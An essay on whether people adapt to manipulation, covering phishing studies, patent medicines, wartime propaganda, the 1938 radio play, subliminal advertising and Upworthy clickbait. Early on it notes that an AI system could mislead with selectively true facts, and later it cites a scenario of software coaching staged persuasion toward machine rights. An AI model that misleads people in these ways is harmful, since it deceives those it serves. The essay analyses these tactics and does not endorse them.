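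Even people who know a tactic need spare attention to recognise it. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises Campbell and Kirmani's (2000) finding that people's suspicions about a persuader's motives depend on how readily such motives come to mind and on having mental capacity to spare. A shopper comparing prices while watching two children has less attention left to question a salesman's motives. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* cites a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which multitasking and a heavy memory load severely impaired people's ability to detect phishing. Busy people also skip training that might have helped them. In San Diego, more than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds.

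Convincing phishing emails are harder to spot even for people who are looking for them. Hakim and colleagues asked students to rate how suspicious 160 emails looked, so the students were on their guard and had nothing else to do. Some of the emails came from an earlier experiment, in which 158 people had received them at home without knowing they were part of a phishing study. The emails that had fooled the most people at home also looked the least suspicious to the students.

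A persuader, whether a salesman or an AI system, can mislead people using only true facts, and may never do anything they recognise as a tactic. A mattress salesman could say, truthfully, that one model has the best reviews of any in the shop, and leave out that the shop stocks only three. A shopper who checks the reviews will find that he was right. Knowing about sales tricks won't help her much in this case, and she would do better to learn more about mattresses.

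## How long did audiences take to adapt to earlier persuasion media?

Phishing trials last for months, too short a time to show a whole public getting used to something new. Older media offer decades of history, and people often say that the public falls for a new medium and then becomes harder to fool. That account can be checked against four American cases: patent-medicine advertising, First World War propaganda, the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, and a 1957 claim about subliminal advertising. In each case, the audience may have changed, or the law, professional rules and the medium may have changed around it.

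### Patent medicines

Patent medicines were remedies sold without a prescription, and hardly any were patented. The historian James Harvey Young writes in *Patent Medicines* (2011) that American makers in the early nineteenth century pioneered brand names, trademarks and distinctive packages, and advertised in newspapers of every region. By 1870, the maker of Ayer's remedies had contracts with 1,900 newspapers and periodicals, according to Pilgrim Hall Museum's *Patent Medicine*.

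The makers promised to cure tuberculosis, epilepsy and cancer, mostly with plant extracts and alcohol. A few products did work. The history blog Points gives the example of John Sappington, a Missouri doctor whose secret fever pills contained quinine, which treats malaria.

Doctors were publishing attacks on patent medicines by the 1840s, but sales kept rising. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, calculates that the average American spent $0.39 a year on them in 1810, $2.94 in 1860, $12.69 in 1889 and $26.07 in 1919, in 2009 dollars. Growth slowed only after 1900, and several brands lasted for a century.

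Buyers of patent medicines got misleading evidence about whether the medicines worked. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams pointed out in *The Great American Fraud* (1905) that most sick people recover whatever they take. People who recovered wrote grateful testimonials, which left out the patients who died. Many makers also added laxatives or stimulants, whose effects buyers could mistake for the start of a cure.

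Even buyers who noticed the failures could have a reason to try again. In Troesken's model, a patient has some medical knowledge κ, which is at least 1, and has seen f failures. The patient puts the chance that the next bottle will work at

1/(κ + f)

and will pay up to that chance multiplied by the value of a cure. If a cure is worth $500 and the patient knows no medicine (κ = 1), one failure cuts the most they will pay from $500 to $250, and a second cuts it to $167. After 3,000 failures they will still pay about 17 cents. A desperate patient can therefore learn from every failure and go on buying, provided the bottles are cheap enough. A new brand name helps the seller further, because the patient may not count the old failures against it.

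The formula guarantees this result because the estimated chance never reaches zero. The model therefore shows how buying could persist, but not that buyers really thought this way. Some evidence from the time fits the model. Troesken quotes a dealer who rented out letters that patients had written to medicine companies, and who recommended these patients as customers because they would "keep on trying new remedies until they die". These patients resemble the university staff who clicked on one phishing email and then on the next.

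Dependence also explains some of the sales. Troesken found opium in only three of 21 well-known brands, and doubts that people bought the rest to get drunk, because spirits cost far less. But temperance campaigners who would never have bought whisky could drink an alcoholic tonic with a clear conscience, and Adams mocks them for their enthusiastic testimonials.

Patent medicine sellers used advances in medical knowledge to make new claims. After scientists showed that germs cause disease, William Radam sold jugs of water mixed with acid and a little red wine as a "Microbe Killer".

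Newspapers could have warned readers, but they had a financial reason not to. Adams describes a contract clause, printed in red, that cancelled a maker's advertising if legislators passed a hostile law. F. J. Cheney, who invented the clause, boasted that he once reminded about forty papers of it and that every one of them printed an article the following week.

Warnings at the counter did not end the trade in patent medicines. A cut-price drugstore in Chicago put up a sign calling them worthless, and its staff told customers they were wasting their money, but patent medicines still made up a third of its business. They made up about two thirds in the average small shop, so the warnings may have put some people off, though a cut-price store probably differed from small shops in other ways too.

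Congress finally passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906. Adams's articles helped, as did the government chemist Harvey Wiley. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, Wiley brought together women's clubs, doctors and pharmacists and made the public more alert to dangerous products. The Act banned false statements about what a medicine contained, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure, even claims to cure cancer. Congress banned those claims in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to defraud people, and according to the FDA they lost several cases. Agres's *100 Years* recounts that an elixir killed 107 people in 1937. A 1938 law required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they did not have to prove that it worked until 1962.

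Patent medicine labels changed more readily than buyers' behavior. According to *The Patent Medicine Fad*, an old newspaper article, American firms labeled the same products "remedy" at home and "cure" in England. Spending per person on patent medicines in the United States rose by another 72 percent between 1919 and 1939. Some of that money presumably went to products that worked, such as aspirin, and the warnings may have contributed to the slower growth after 1900. But the continued rise suggests that the public had not learned to refuse patent medicines.

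### War propaganda

Governments had lied in earlier wars, but in the First World War they ran campaigns through every available medium at once. The United States set up the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, days after entering the war. The committee produced posters, films and press releases, and organised about 75,000 volunteers to give four-minute speeches in cinemas and other public places.

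Nobody knows how many people the US Committee on Public Information fooled during the First World War. Modern opinion polls did not yet exist, and some of the best-known claims about the committee's power come from its own chairman, George Creel, who published a proud account of its work in 1920. The government was also prosecuting people who spoke against the war, so many who kept quiet may not have believed what the committee told them.

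First World War propaganda took years to correct. In April 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat. The British foreign secretary told Parliament in December 1925 that he accepted Germany's denial. Books about wartime lies followed, and by 1937 most Americans polled by George Gallup said that entering the war had been a mistake. This change of opinion doesn't show that they could now recognise a propagandist's methods.

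The Institute for Propaganda Analysis opened in 1937 to teach people to recognize propaganda. One of its founders, Clyde Miller, had been a reporter in Cleveland during the First World War. He had written patriotic columns, joined vigilante "spy hunts" and testified for the prosecution of Eugene Debs, a socialist leader who had spoken against the war. The institute gave schools and discussion groups a list of seven devices to look for, including name-calling, testimonials and appeals to join the crowd. By then its members were at least as worried about propagandists of the 1930s, such as the radio priest Father Coughlin, as about the propaganda of the First World War. The institute closed in 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War.

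By that time many people had become suspicious of atrocity stories in general, even though German troops really had killed thousands of Belgian and French civilians in 1914. In August 1943 a senior British intelligence official wrote that reports of gas chambers in Poland reminded him of the corpse story, and advised against endorsing them in public. The reports were true, but he had become more suspicious without getting better at telling true stories from false ones, like the people in Singh and colleagues' phishing experiment who began to flag legitimate emails.

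### The Martian broadcast

On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Much of the play imitated a music programme that newsreaders kept interrupting with reports of Martians in New Jersey. Americans had followed the Munich crisis through real bulletins of this kind a month earlier. The device was unusual, but the BBC had already alarmed some British listeners in 1926 with a spoof report of a riot in London.

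According to legend, Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* sent terrified Americans into the streets across the country. The ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and about 2 percent said they were listening to Welles. The usual figure of a million or more frightened people comes from a 1940 book by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. He put the audience at six million, based partly on a survey taken weeks later, when some people may have confused reading about the broadcast with hearing it. He estimated that 28 percent of listeners took the play for news and that 70 percent of those were frightened or disturbed, or about 1.2 million people.

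Even that estimate is less than 1 percent of the population at the time, and it includes people who were merely uneasy. Cantril's vivid interviews make the panic seem more typical than it was, because he chose most of his interviewees for having been upset. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising and they wanted to make it look irresponsible. A 1957 CBS drama and a 1975 television film, *The Night That Panicked America*, later kept the legend going.

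Some listeners were frightened, but most of them could find out the truth the same night by trying another station, ringing a neighbour or listening until an announcer explained that it was a play. By early December CBS had promised not to use simulated news in drama where it might cause alarm, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, took no further action.

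This change in what broadcasters did meant that American listeners seldom faced the same test again, so any change in the audience is hard to detect. In February 1949 a station in Quito, Ecuador, staged its own Martian invasion. Many people believed it, and when they learned the truth a crowd set fire to the station's building and several people died. Listeners in Quito evidently either didn't know about the 1938 broadcast or weren't helped by knowing about it.

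### Subliminal advertising

In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told reporters in New York that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice them. He claimed that Coca-Cola sales had risen by about 18 percent and popcorn sales by more than half. If he had been right, experience would have been little defence, since people can't learn to recognise a message they never consciously see.

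Vicary never managed to reproduce his result. In January 1958 he demonstrated the technique to politicians and officials in Washington, but it did not obviously make them want popcorn. Soon afterwards the Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "Telephone now" 352 times during a television programme and asked viewers to guess the message. Telephone calls did not increase. Nearly half of those who wrote in said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, as Vicary's publicity would have led them to expect.

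In 1962 Vicary admitted in an interview that the experiment had been a gimmick to save his failing business. Accounts differ on whether he confessed to inventing the results or only to having too little data. Later researchers have found small effects under narrow conditions, such as on which drink people choose when they are already thirsty, but nothing that supports his sales figures.

Institutions reacted quickly to reports of subliminal advertising, although what was reported probably never happened. American broadcasters' trade body ruled out the practice within a year. The FCC declared it contrary to the public interest in January 1974, after complaints about a television commercial for a game.

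Vicary did fool people, but he did it with a press announcement, and people have been poor at resisting that. In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, decades after his admission, most Americans who had heard of subliminal advertising thought advertisers used it.

### How long each change took

| Case | From | To | Lag | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent medicines | Magazine advertisement for a cure-all, 1824 | Federal law on labels, 1906 | 82 years | Dates firm; choice of start a judgment |
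| Patent medicines | Federal law on labels, 1906 | Ban on false claims of a cure, 1912 | 6 years | Firm |
| Patent medicines | Magazine advertisement, 1824 | Most buyers resistant | Not by 1939 | Judgment, from spending |
| War propaganda | Corpse story, April 1917 | Official disavowal, December 1925 | Over 8 years | Firm |
| War propaganda | US committee, 1917 | Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937 | 20 years | Dates firm; link between them a judgment |
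| War propaganda | US committee, 1917 | Widespread distrust of atrocity stories | 10 to 20 years | Judgment |
| *The War of the Worlds* | Broadcast, October 1938 | Most frightened listeners learn the truth | Hours | Judgment |
| *The War of the Worlds* | Broadcast, October 1938 | CBS's promise, by early December 1938 | About 5 weeks | Firm |
| Subliminal advertising | Vicary's claim, 1957 | Broadcasters' ban, 1958 | Under a year | Firm |
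| Subliminal advertising | Vicary's claim, 1957 | Vicary's admission, 1962 | 5 years | Date firm; content disputed |
| Subliminal advertising | Vicary's claim, 1957 | FCC statement, 1974 | 16 years | Firm |
| Subliminal advertising | Vicary's claim, 1957 | Public stops believing it | Not by the 1990s | Judgment, from surveys |

Every estimate of how long audiences took to adapt is a judgment. Historians can date a law or a confession, but nobody measured how easily people fell for the same message before and after a warning. This is much easier to measure with online headlines, where every click is recorded.

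Institutions took between five weeks and 82 years to respond, and the delay bore little relation to the harm done. Broadcasters acted fastest, against a one-hour play and a technique that didn't work, and they lost almost nothing by giving up either. Lawmakers acted slowest, against medicine makers. Doctors of the time said that one teething medicine had killed ten children in three years. The medicine makers spent part of their income paying newspapers not to print warnings, to delay the adaptation that Doctorow argued deprives manipulators of income.

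The two most famous stories of helpless audiences have the weakest evidence behind them. If few Americans mistook the 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds" for news, their calm in later years doesn't show that they had learned anything. Perhaps audiences were never very gullible. Several of those who described the public as easy to manipulate also stood to gain from saying so. Creel was defending his record, Vicary was looking for clients, and the newspapers wanted to discredit radio, their rival.

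### The tricks that history leaves out

People remember the airport flower as a trick because it stopped working. When people never learn to resist a trick, they have no story to tell about how they adapted to it. They may not think of it as a trick, and may just call it advertising or good manners.

Average adaptation times taken from famous cases are distorted when they leave out the tricks that still work. Suppose ten tricks start in the same year, people learn to resist five of them after ten years, and the other five keep working indefinitely. Someone who looks only at the tricks that ended will conclude that adaptation takes ten years, even though people never adapted to half of them. Estimating lifespans from the graves in a young town's cemetery has the same problem, because it leaves out everyone who is still alive.

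The surviving record also omits tricks that failed almost at once. Troesken cites a claim from the time that not one in a thousand patent-medicine sellers succeeded, and hardly anybody remembers the ones that failed. Some may have had bad products or bad luck, but others may have tried pitches that people saw through within weeks. The record therefore leaves out both the fastest adaptation and the slowest, and we can't tell from it which omission is larger.

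At least one old practice, the advertisement disguised as news, has kept working for generations. Troesken lists examples from American magazines of 1881 and 1883 in which medicine companies disguised advertisements as articles. In 1912 Congress required newspapers that used a cheap postal rate to mark paid articles as advertisements. Publishers and advertisers still use the format, now also online, where they call it sponsored content. Labels made a difference in Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis, which they would not have done if readers could already see through the disguise.

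## Did readers become immune to clickbait?

The richest record of clicks on headlines comes from Upworthy, an American site launched in March 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Merriam-Webster defines clickbait as something designed to make readers want to click on a link, especially one that leads to content of dubious value. A headline is an exploit when people open a story because of it and then wish they hadn't, though many of Upworthy's readers presumably liked what they found.

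Within two years Upworthy had over 80 million visitors a month, more than the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, according to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019), a draft paper by the political scientist Kevin Munger and colleagues. By November 2014 it had only 20 million. Doctorow counts its headlines among the things people quickly got tired of. But Upworthy relied on Facebook to spread its stories, and Facebook changed how it ranked posts just as Upworthy reached its peak. Readers may have learned to resist the headlines or may just have stopped seeing them.

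### The curiosity gap

One of Upworthy's first successes was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) recounts that the founders changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. The new caption hints at a surprise that readers have to click to discover. Publishers call this a curiosity gap. Words such as "this", "she" or "here's why" often create one, because they refer to something that only the story explains.

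People seem most curious about a subject when they know something about it but not everything. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias cite an experiment in which people were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they were about 50 percent confident that they knew it. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, readers who learned that they already knew a third of a chapter's material were more likely to read it than readers who got no such information. A headline writer therefore has to reveal some of the story, but not too much. Readers also can't judge a story until they have read it, so a headline can promise more than the story delivers.

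Upworthy found its headlines by large-scale trial and error. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) reports that staff had to write 25 for every story. Editors picked usually four or five, and software showed each visitor one at random. The editors watched the clicks, stopped the test when they were satisfied and published the winner, or occasionally another version they preferred. If all the headlines did badly, they could write new ones and test again. The search was only partly automated, because people wrote the headlines and made the final choice.

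### What the tests found

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of every test that Upworthy ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015, a total of 32,487 tests, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Upworthy showed each visitor a version chosen at random, so researchers can compare headlines for the same story without worrying that one had a more interested audience.

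*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the archive to estimate how particular kinds of words change the click rate. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) examined which features the winning headlines had in 24,333 pairs, each written for a single story. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias studied concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what the words describe. On their scale, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

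| Feature of the headline | Result | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One more negative word | 2.3% more clicks | Robertson and colleagues |
| One more positive word | 1.0% fewer clicks | Robertson and colleagues |
| Negative word, when the rival headline has none | Wins about 54 times in 100 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| Longer than the rival | Wins about 52 times in 100 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| "I", "me" or "my", when the rival has none | Wins about 56 times in 100 | Gligorić and colleagues |
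| More concrete, when all the versions are very vague | Click rate of 0.91%, against 0.86% for the vaguer version | Aubin Le Quéré and Matias |
| More concrete, when all the versions are very concrete | Click rate of 1.06%, against 1.17% for the vaguer version | Aubin Le Quéré and Matias |

These effects are small. On average, 139 of every 10,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, and one more negative word would add about three clicks. In about half of the tests, the headlines were concrete enough that a vaguer one did better, while in 9 percent they were so vague that a more concrete one did better. The rest showed no clear difference.

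Two headlines for the same story could still get very different click rates, such as 0.92 percent and 0.21 percent in one of Robertson and colleagues' examples. General features of the wording explain little of this difference. When Gligorić and colleagues combined all the features they had measured, they could pick the winner of a pair only 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Upworthy's editors could find a winning headline by testing it, but neither they nor their readers could have predicted from a few simple rules which headlines would be hardest to resist.

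Part of the archive is also faulty. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) warn that 7,004 of the tests, or 22 percent, were probably not random. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the site's system for handling heavy traffic seems to have shown everybody one version for a while, then another, so a headline could win because it ran at a better time of day. The studies by Robertson and colleagues and by Gligorić and colleagues were published before this correction. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias started with 17,867 tests, while Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743. The difference is about what leaving out the faulty months would produce.

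### Did the headlines wear out?

Click rates fell over the period covered by the Upworthy archive. Robertson and colleagues' estimates imply that a headline published one standard deviation later had about 27 percent lower odds of getting a click. If Upworthy spread its tests evenly over the period, one standard deviation is about eight months, and click rates fell by roughly 38 percent a year. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's headlines worked best while they were new to readers.

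This is what we would expect if readers were adapting, but other changes could produce the same trend. Upworthy changed its page layout during these years, and it sometimes put the test headline at the bottom of a page. Visitors who never scrolled down to the headline still counted as having seen it. The audience changed too, since a popular story about a celebrity could bring in many of that celebrity's fans for a day. And the tests ran only on Upworthy's site, so they missed anyone who had tired of it and stopped visiting.

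A general fall in clicks is also different from resistance to a particular trick. If readers had learned to see through curiosity gaps, a vague headline's lead over a plain one for the same story should have shrunk from month to month. Changes in layout or audience would affect this comparison much less, because both headlines would appear in the same place to the same mix of people. Nieman Lab reports that positive and negative words lost some of their effect over time, but the trend Robertson and colleagues describe is in overall click rates. Gligorić and colleagues average their results over the whole period. The archive records when Upworthy created each headline, so researchers could still make the comparison, but excluding the faulty months would remove the time when Upworthy was most popular.

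Other experiments hint that curiosity headlines became less effective. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results from laboratory and field experiments that compared curiosity headlines with plainer ones. The two results that favoured curiosity headlines appeared in 2002 and 2014, the three that favoured plainer ones appeared in 2019 and 2021, and the other four were inconclusive or mixed. That order is consistent with readers adapting, but the experiments used different kinds of headline and measured different things, from ratings of interest to clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias think the results conflict because some of the headlines were too vague and others were not vague enough.

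If experience protects people, those who have seen the most clickbait should like it least. Munger and colleagues offered people a choice of headlines, some with an attention-grabbing phrase added, and older people chose the clickbait versions more often. The researchers also cite research at Facebook in which older people and less experienced users were more likely to click on spam. Both results would make sense if people learned from experience online. But *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* (2020), a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), adds that frequent Facebook users in one of the two samples liked clickbait more than other people did. Perhaps people who enjoy clickbait spend more time on Facebook, but the finding is still poor evidence that seeing a lot of clickbait makes people resistant to it.

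### What Facebook changed

According to Munger and colleagues, Facebook began in November 2013 to use the time people spent reading a story to judge whether they regretted opening it. If people clicked on a story and came straight back, Facebook showed it to fewer others. In 2016 it had people label headlines that withheld information or misled readers, trained software to recognise more of them, and demoted publishers that used them often. In 2017 it began to demote individual posts as well.

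Facebook's first change fits the timing of Upworthy's collapse much better than the changes of 2016 and 2017, which came too late to explain it. According to Gligorić and colleagues, Upworthy had 80 million visitors in November 2013. That month, Facebook began penalising stories that people quickly abandoned, and a year later three quarters of those visitors had gone. It would be surprising if tens of millions of people had all learned to resist the same kind of headline at that moment, after 20 months of audience growth. Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley didn't apologise for having "kind of broke the internet" until March 2015, so a change of attitude at the company can't explain the fall either.

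As a rough estimate, if click rates on Facebook had dropped by the same 38 percent as on Upworthy's own pages, Upworthy's audience would have shrunk from 80 million to about 50 million. Something else would have to explain the loss of another 30 million, and Facebook's ranking is the obvious candidate. But fewer clicks would also have led to fewer shares, which would have shrunk the audience further even if Facebook had changed nothing. Many other publishers had copied Upworthy's style by then, and some of its visitors may have left for the same kind of headline elsewhere.

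Facebook's 2017 ranking change probably also explains much of the fall in sharing that followed, because the fall was so large and came so soon. Munger and colleagues rely on data from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks how content spreads online. Before the change, people shared the most popular curiosity-gap headlines millions of times each. Afterwards, only two got more than 200,000 shares. But BuzzSumo found that people were sharing less of everything, so some of the drop may have had nothing to do with clickbait. Robertson and colleagues also point out that sharing is public, whereas clicking is private. Once clickbait had a bad name, people may have been embarrassed to share it but still clicked on it.

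Facebook probably did more than readers to curb clickbait, but its 2013 change depended on readers' behaviour. The people who clicked and came straight back had fallen for the headline, and may well have fallen for the next one too. Facebook used their disappointment to protect people who had not yet seen the story, without those people having to learn anything. This was adaptation by an institution, and it was fast by historical standards. Facebook took 20 months from Upworthy's launch to penalise stories that disappointed readers, and about four years to penalise the wording of headlines, whereas the first federal law on patent-medicine labels took 82 years.

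Nobody can tell whether readers would eventually have become immune to clickbait on their own, because Facebook acted so soon and its changes reduced the exposure they might have learned from.

### Clickbait style in ordinary news

While Upworthy was losing its audience, respectable newspapers were starting to write headlines more like Upworthy's. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines. Around nine million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and the Australian broadcaster ABC, going back roughly two decades. The rest came from news sites in 20 countries from 2010 onwards. The benchmarks were Upworthy's headlines and the titles of scientific papers.

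On many measures, news headlines became less like the scientific titles and more like Upworthy's headlines. They grew by about a quarter of a word a year, or five words over two decades. More of them were negative, and more contained verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why" and "what". In 2000 about half of the headlines in the *New York Times* were bare noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but this style became much less common. The trends were similar in outlets with high and lower reliability ratings, although Nickl and colleagues left out those with the worst ratings.

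The study measured which headlines editors published, not how well they worked. Editors can test headlines, as Upworthy did and the *New York Times* does, so it would be odd for them to keep moving towards a style that readers had learned to avoid. But headlines also changed because websites have more room for long ones than printed pages do, and because journalists copy each other. Nickl and colleagues mention an experiment in which journalists rewrote headlines for online readers and made them longer, even though the longer ones got no more clicks. A headline can also contain a pronoun or a verb without being an exploit.

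The change in style also makes clickbait harder to recognise. A reader who avoided every long, chatty, negative headline in 2013 would have missed a lot of Upworthy but little of the *Guardian*. The same reader would now miss a good deal of ordinary news. Nickl and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that looks for misinformation by its style, because many of the features it relies on have become common in established newspapers.

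### From curiosity to partisanship

Publishers who could no longer rely on curiosity had other ways to get clicks. BuzzSumo reported that clickbait-style headlines and lists had become far less effective by 2018, but that people were sharing more "tribal and partisan" material. Munger and colleagues call the new style partisan emotional clickbait, meaning headlines that appeal directly to the feelings of one party's supporters. Their example, from the *New York Post* in May 2016, is "Democrats are freaking out over a possible President Trump." The headline doesn't withhold information to make readers curious. A Republican can enjoy it without clicking, but may click for more of the same enjoyment.

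Such a headline gets past a defence that looks for missing information. It may also get past one that measures regret, because a reader who wanted to see opponents upset will probably stay to read about it. Tabloids had used partisan headlines long before Facebook existed, so publishers seem to have shifted from one known tactic to another. The evidence for this shift comes mostly from BuzzSumo. Munger and colleagues say that no academic research had established it, and doubt that any could appear before the market changed again.

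They also tested whether the new headlines do harm. They gave people the same news story about American jobs under either a plain headline, such as "Trump economic policies working", or a partisan one, such as "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" They ran the test on two samples, one recruited from an online labour market and the other through an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. In both, the partisan headline had no detectable effect on how people felt about the parties, how much they trusted the media or what they remembered.

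It is therefore unclear whether partisan headlines are exploits. Someone who clicks on one, reads the story and doesn't regret it may have got what they wanted. The harm, if there is any, may come from which stories people choose to read, and the experiment couldn't measure that because participants didn't choose their stories.

Munger told CSMaP that anybody who follows the news has already seen many headlines like these and is unlikely to find them very compelling in an experiment. If he is right, readers got used to the tactic within a few years of its becoming common. But the experiment had no comparison group of people who had never seen such headlines, so the result would look the same if the headlines had never had much effect on anyone.

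## Can people resist a trick they have never met?

Someone who never opens links in unexpected messages doesn't need to know the latest phishing trick. Her habit also protects her against tricks that nobody has invented yet, but it makes her miss some real delivery notices. The pessimistic argument depends on two assumptions, that resistance to an exploit requires earlier exposure to it and that this resistance doesn't carry over to new exploits. General habits like hers are evidence against both assumptions if enough people have them and can tolerate the drawbacks.

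### Checks that everyone makes

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that everybody has some general protection. They call it epistemic vigilance, meaning the mental checks people make on what others tell them. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also keep track of where the strangers are going, mostly without noticing.

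Some of these checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it, so a friend may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Other checks concern the content. Listeners can't understand a claim without recalling something about its subject, so they notice many contradictions with little extra effort. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know doctors train for many years, so you will doubt either Lucy or Gil's profession, even if nobody has ever lied to you about someone's age.

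Some older experiments suggested that people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

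Children check what they are told from an early age. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. They can hardly have learned this from long experience of being cheated. But although preferring accurate informants doesn't require knowing any particular trick, it still requires experience with the informant.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

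Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that if listening to others had harmed our ancestors on average, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust each other. On this view, people could come to depend on communication only because they could tell useful messages from harmful ones.

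According to Mercier, people by default reject a claim that conflicts with what they believe, unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. He adds that tired or distracted people stop changing their minds rather than becoming easier to persuade.

This and the finding that multitasking makes people worse at spotting phishing can both be true, because clicking on a link seldom requires anyone to change their mind. An email about a new vacation policy, like the one that worked so well in the San Diego trial, doesn't conflict with anything an employee believes and appears to come from her employer. Mercier's default protects people against surprising claims from strangers, so an attacker has good reason to send ordinary requests that seem to come from colleagues.

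The evolutionary argument also concerns averages. As the earlier example showed, a reader who trusts every message can still benefit overall when a few are deceptive. Evolution could therefore favour listeners who regularly fall for tricks.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that vigilance also makes speakers more honest, because they gain less by lying when listeners check. But speakers are honest partly because they may meet the same people again with a damaged reputation. A scammer who abandons an email address after each attempt has no reputation to lose. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people exaggerate human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

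Vigilance also stops people from accepting things that are true, which Mercier considers the more common mistake today. He points out that people who refuse vaccines have all heard the correct information and rejected it. People are stubborn even on neutral questions. When they guess the length of the Nile and then learn the guess of someone equally well informed, they move on average only a third of the way towards it.

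### Refusing to be argued into things

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more drastic defence in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and now accepts whatever professors of archaeology believe.

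Epistemic learned helplessness is the policy of not acting on an argument merely because you can't refute it. Alexander defends it with probability theory. Suppose a strange theory has a 1 percent chance of being true before you hear any argument for it. If 90 percent of true theories and 30 percent of false ones come with a convincing argument, hearing one raises the chance to about 3 percent. If 90 percent of false theories also come with one, the chance stays at 1 percent. If somebody uses automated search mainly to promote false claims, a brilliant argument from an unknown source might even become a reason to doubt its conclusion.

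Alexander acquired this defence by being fooled, so his story doesn't show that people can resist without any exposure. He suspects that very clever people often lack it because they have seldom met an argument above their level. Once he had it, though, it protected him from cranks he had never read, which is some evidence that resistance can carry over to new tricks. This is only one man's recollection, and the staff who kept clicking on the same sort of phishing email show that being fooled often teaches people much less.

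The main objection is that the policy protects whatever people already believe, including their mistakes. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also concedes that only people who don't follow the policy can find out that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

A patient persuader might also avoid making any claim that sounds weird. In the Center on Long-Term Risk version of his post, Kokotajlo imagines software that coaches someone to raise a puzzling philosophical argument, let the target get flustered, sympathize and change the subject. In his invented figures, half of the targets go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. The scenario illustrates how a persuader could lead someone to a strange conclusion without ever asking for a large change of mind.

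### What general distrust costs

Suppose a company follows a rule that stops 95 percent of manipulative requests, including new kinds, and 20 percent of honest ones. If 100 of its 10,000 requests are manipulative, the rule stops 95 of them. It also stops 1,980 of the 9,900 honest requests, or nearly 21 for every manipulative one it stops.

Whether the rule is worth following depends on how much harm each manipulative request does. Suppose the company gains 1 from accepting an honest request and loses 19 from accepting a manipulative one. Accepting everything then brings in 9,900 − 1,900 = 8,000, while following the rule brings in 7,920 − 95 = 7,825, so the company would do slightly better to accept everything. If it instead loses 100 from each manipulative request it accepts, accepting everything loses 100 overall and following the rule brings in 7,420.

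In general, with q as the manipulative share and b and c as the gain and the cost, the rule beats accepting everything when

0.95qc > 0.2(1 − q)b

With b = 1 and c = 19, even a rule that stops almost every attack does more harm than good unless more than about 1.1 percent of requests are manipulative.

### Waiting, phoning and asking a colleague

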